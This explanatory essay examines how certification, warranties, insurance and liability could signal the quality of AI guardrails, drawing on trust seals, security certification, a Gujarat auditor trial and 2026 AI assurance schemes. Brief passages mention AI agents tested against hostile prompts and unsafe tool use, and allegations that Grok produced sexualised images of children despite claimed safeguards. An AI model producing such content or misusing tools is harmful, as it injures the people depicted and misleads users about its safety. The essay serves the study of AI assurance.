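A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones. In this case, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less for having it.

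TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites said about themselves. It revoked two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and required no changes in response. None of the 61 sites that held the seal in July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so dubious sites could profit for years from the reputation of the respectable companies that joined first.

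Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also penalised things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as heavy emailing, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still fail. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. That may be true without contradicting Edelman, because a scheme can improve each applicant a little and still attract the worst applicants.

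BBBOnLine, a rival seal, cost about the same but required a closer examination. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. That is promising, but if its sites had been no better than average, three or fewer would still have been untrustworthy about 7% of the time by chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants but had issued only 631 seals when it stopped accepting new applications, apparently because so few sites had taken part. TRUSTe, which had the easier examination, continued.

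### Laboratories that vendors choose

Governments have run certification schemes for security products since the 1980s. Anderson and Fuloria describe the first American scheme in *Certification and Evaluation*. Engineers at a division of the National Security Agency examined each product themselves, which often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Its international successor, the Common Criteria, let commercial laboratories do most of the work. Governments license the laboratories, but vendors choose and pay them, so each vendor has an incentive to choose the one that will be most lenient with its product.

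Licensing did little to prevent this. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even when flaws came to light in products it had passed. British banks described their card terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the standard used, tampering with one terminal should have cost at least $25,000, but researchers found the two most common models trivial to tamper with. The government agency in charge disclaimed responsibility because a laboratory had evaluated the terminals but nobody had certified them. The banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name and results secret.

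Even an honest certificate can cover less than buyers suppose. IBM's 4758, a device for protecting encryption keys, was the first to earn the top grade in a separate American scheme. Most of IBM's customers did not know that the certificate covered only the hardware, and Anderson's group extracted the keys by attacking the software. Buyers of an AI agent could easily make the same mistake if they run a different version of its model or a different set of tools from the one the auditor examined.

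The scheme had few defenders by 2007, when Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quoted the director of product certification at Symantec, a large security vendor, as saying "We're just going through the motions." But these sources offer only cases and opinions. None compares certified products with uncertified ones, as Edelman did for websites, so the evidence shows that the certificates were unreliable but not that certified products were worse.

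### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The auditors faced strict formal rules, including a limit of three years in a row at any plant and the loss of their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost.

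Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They chose half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
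3. An independent agency repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system that share was 23 percentage points lower. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants reported more truthfully on the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from removing dishonest auditors. Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

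Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

A testing scheme for guardrails could copy all four changes. A fund that buyers or insurers paid into would assign each product a laboratory, and a second laboratory would repeat a fifth of the tests. But a plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Guardrail vendors can stay out of a voluntary scheme or leave it, as several large security vendors left MITRE's evaluations. The auditors in Gujarat also had a legal pollution limit to measure against, and guardrail testers have no agreed equivalent.

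### Why sellers may prefer an inaccurate certificate

Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, found a reason why even vendors with good products might not want accurate certificates. Suppose two guardrails are both worth 90 to buyers, on a scale where products range evenly from 80 to 100. An accurate certificate shows that they are equal, so the vendors can compete only on price and neither earns much. Now suppose every vendor gets a certificate that is right half the time and otherwise gives a random grade. If one guardrail is graded 100 and the other 80, sensible buyers expect them to be worth 95 and 85. The vendor with the higher grade can then charge 10 more, although the two products are equally good.

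But an inaccurate certificate also hides real differences that a better vendor could charge for. In Shapiro and Vu's theory, this loss outweighs the benefit when buyers care only about average quality. Inaccurate certificates can be more profitable if buyers are loss-averse, meaning that getting less than they expected hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them.

They tested this at a Vietnamese university with groups of two sellers and two buyers who traded for real money. The table gives the sellers' average profits.

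| Range of quality | Accurate certificates | Inaccurate certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 42.61 | 44.83 | +5% |
| 80 to 100 | 45.82 | 64.06 | +40% |

Sellers profited most from inaccurate certificates when products were similar, while buyers earned significantly more when certificates were accurate. Part of the gap in sellers' profits arose because they bought accurate certificates more often and so spent more on fees. But when products ranged from 80 to 100, inaccurate certificates were more profitable for sellers even before fees.

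The experiment also bears on Grossman's argument that buyers should treat silence as bad news. When products were worth between 50 and 100 and neither seller showed a certificate, buyers bought less often than they did in a market where no certificates existed. So people can draw that conclusion, at least in a small market where they know certificates are on offer. When the worst product was worth 80, buyers hardly reacted to the lack of certificates.

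The inaccuracy in this experiment was random and didn't favour whoever paid, and the buyers were not companies. Still, the best guardrails scored almost the same in the neutral tests, and vendors of near-identical products have the most to gain from a vague certificate. Buyers have a reason to pay for an accurate certificate because they benefit from it.

### What security warranties cover

A warranty costs a vendor money only when the product fails, so a vendor with a better product can offer one more cheaply. Suppose a company expects to lose $200,000 a year to attacks. A guardrail that prevents 80% of the loss leaves $40,000, and one that prevents 60% leaves $80,000. If both vendors promised to repay the remaining losses, the weaker vendor would pay $40,000 a year more. A buyer could then ignore detection rates and choose the vendor that offered full cover at the lower price.

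Real warranties are much narrower. Woods and Moore examined 15 that came with security products at no extra charge. Ten offered only to repair or replace a faulty product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four paid for costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered fines or claims by third parties.

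If exclusions leave only a twentieth of the losses covered, the same promise costs the weaker guardrail vendor just $2,000 a year more than it costs its rival, so the weaker vendor can easily afford to look equally confident. Woods and Moore point out that a vendor can also afford this by raising the product's price to cover the claims. They did not study prices, so they could not say how many vendors do this.

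The exclusions can still help a careful reader. A backup provider would not pay for breaches that began with weak or stolen passwords. The firm with the $5 million limit, which reviews source code, excluded attacks on previously unknown flaws and defined known flaws partly by a list of 122. One monitoring company paid only for attacks by advanced, persistent groups, which Woods and Moore found odd because ordinary attacks should be easier to detect. Several vendors required customers to maintain the product properly without defining proper maintenance, and one insisted on controlling the settings.

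Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties shifted too little risk to fix the market but did discourage vendors from exaggerating. A guardrail buyer would learn more from a warranty clause that excluded attacks in languages other than English than from most advertisements.

### How an insurer could do the judging

An insurer's premiums can reflect the quality of a guardrail. Suppose an insurer covers all of the company's losses and knows how well both guardrails work. To break even, it must charge at least $80,000 with the built-in guardrail and $40,000 with the specialist's. In the bundling example, the specialist's guardrail cost $35,000 including integration, and a buyer who saw a 50% chance that it was better kept the free one. The $40,000 discount exceeds that cost, so switching is worthwhile even if the buyer remains just as doubtful.

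The insurance has to cover most of the loss for this to work. If f is the share of losses covered, the doubtful buyer switches when

40,000f + 20,000(1 − f) ≥ 35,000

so f must be at least 75%. With half the losses covered, the buyer keeps the weaker tool.

The insurer must also find out which guardrail is better. Detecting a tool that cuts the yearly claim rate from 1.5% to 1.2% takes records from about 23,000 insured companies per tool, by the sample-size formula used for test attacks. An insurer could reach that number much sooner for a popular built-in guardrail than for one from a new specialist, so pricing by claims alone might add to the platform's advantage. At-Bay's rankings of email products were unstable for the smaller vendors. An insurer could avoid waiting for claims by testing the tools itself.

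Insurers have done this in other fields. Underwriters' Laboratories began in 1894 by evaluating fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry, according to Anderson and Fuloria. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) adds that American car insurers founded an institute in 1959 whose crash-test ratings have shaped car design for decades. By contrast, it reports that the computer insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers were doing.

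More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from coming policies, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers have no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Those that do use them will charge no premium for AI losses, so they can't reward a better guardrail with a lower one. According to CSIS, the main causes of the exclusions include insurers' ignorance of how customers use AI and the wide range of losses, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Insurers also fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A better guardrail would do little about copyright claims, so insurers need to know more than how good a customer's safety tools are.

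A few specialists do offer cover. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes a Canadian agency that sells only AI liability insurance. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, which is a check on paperwork. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, which is much closer to pricing quality. CSIS puts the upper limit of specialist cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

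### Making the seller pay

Liability goes further than insurance, because the buyer doesn't even have to compare prices. In the lemons example a vendor saved $50,000 a year per customer by supplying the weak guardrail instead of the good one, and the customer lost $70,000 in protection. If courts made the vendor pay a share x of that loss, it would keep quality up when

70x ≥ 50

or when it bore at least 71%. The buyer would not need to understand guardrails, only to recognise and prove the loss afterwards. If customers could do that half the time, even full liability would cost the vendor an expected $35,000, and cutting quality would still pay.

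Woods and Moore stress the difficulty of proof. A customer has to show that the faulty product caused the harm, which is very hard because most companies run so many overlapping defences.

Contracts weaken liability further. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms, though they cover some copyright claims. A guardrail vendor with the same clause would bear little of the loss from a rare disaster. If the $70,000 expected loss is a 1% chance of losing $7 million, a vendor that charges $65,000 a year would expect to pay $650 under this cap.

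Liability can also fall on the wrong party. Europe gave legal force to signatures made with approved electronic devices, so a device's owner was liable for any signature that appeared to come from it, even a forged one. Anderson and Fuloria cite this as one reason hardly anyone bought the devices.

The law can also punish false claims about safety. On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of telling users that their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and non-consenting adults. Virginia's only count is for misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design.

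The states still have to prove their allegations. If they succeed, vendors would have more reason to avoid false promises, a condition Grossman assumes in his apple-box argument. Vendors could respond by promising less, with vague claims such as AWS's "up to 88%".

### The AI schemes of 2026

Most AI schemes examine a company or a whole AI system, not the guardrail inside it. The table compares five of them.

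| Scheme | What it examines | Who chooses and pays | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | The company under audit | A certificate, with no detection rate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's response to test attacks, plus documents | The agent's vendor | A badge, and whatever the vendor shares of the report |
| UK assurance plans | The skills and conduct of assessors | The client, as now | No test results |
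| Licensed private verifiers | Whether developers meet safety goals | Usually the developer | Varies by proposal |
| AI insurance | From questionnaires to the insurer's own tests | The insurer examines, the customer pays premiums | Usually only the customer's own price |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited body, which reviews documents and design and then checks whether the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. A company with sound procedures for choosing and reviewing its tools could hold one and still use a guardrail that misses half of all attacks.

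An accusation from March 2026 illustrates how an audit of procedures might become meaningless. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common schemes for checking a company's security. The whistleblower also said Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Hundreds of companies may be relying on such reports. Delve denies the accusations and says it does not issue compliance reports.

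In *Delve*, the original account, deepdelver says customers mostly signed ready-made documents. The accusations IANS describes don't involve AI certificates, but Delve's listing on AWS Marketplace also offers help with the AI management standard ISO 42001. The Gujarat case suggests a warning sign any buyer can check. If an audit costs less or takes less time than the testing would, the auditor probably hasn't done the testing.

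AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring protection. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it for AI agents in 2025. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists tests for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and hostile prompts. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every three months, which suits products that change often. An agent whose guardrail is too weak should fail, so its vendor has a reason to buy a better one even if the agent's customers know nothing about guardrails.

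How well a certificate signals quality depends on the pass mark and on who checks. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, and that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety requirements. Schellman, the first approved auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's staff finding gaps and working with the client on them. BSI, the British Standards Institution, audits the policies and operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

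AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and profits from the insurance that a certificate makes available. Its founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports a similar argument from AIUC's founder, that insurance creates an incentive to reduce risk. But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer writes. If so, the partner bears most of the loss from a bad certificate, and AIUC risks mainly its future commission. Mindgard also has a testing business, which may gain from doubts about AIUC's testing.

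Publishing test results would resolve much of buyers' uncertainty about quality. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that its agents had been through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417, enough to measure a 90% success rate to within about three points. But a buyer can't judge the agents from the number of tests without knowing how many failed in each category. Certified vendors receive a report with their results, which a buyer can ask to see.

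The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance starts with the assessors, setting out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to professional certification. Better-trained assessors should make fewer honest mistakes. But Duflo and colleagues found that whether the same auditor reported truthfully depended on who was paying, and certifying assessors would not change that.

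### Private verifiers or compulsory insurance

Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version that gives participating AI companies "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the idea's progress by 2026. Connecticut created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them. A California bill that offered a shield from lawsuits failed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, but it has not become law.

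In most of these plans, the developer would pick and pay its verifier, much as vendors do under the Common Criteria. LawAI instead proposes compulsory liability insurance. Unlike TRUSTe, an insurer would lose its own money if it judged a developer too leniently.

However, insurers may be unable to provide enough cover. Specialist policies stop at about $50 million, while lawsuits against the largest developers run into billions. CSIS recommends a government backstop for the worst losses, a national database of AI incidents, and licensed verifiers who would tell insurers what their customers are doing.

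The two proposals would fit together if the insurer, not the developer, chose and paid the verifier. Customers would cover the cost through their premiums, as factories could have done through Gujarat's central fund. Some of the money for independent audits already comes from people who expect to profit from them. Fortune (2026) reports that AIUC and Fathom are among the funders of a new non-profit institute, founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, that calls for audits of the most advanced AI models. Brundage thinks large companies that buy AI could demand such audits, as could insurers. An insurer that demanded an audit would want it to find any problems, since the insurer would be paying the claims.
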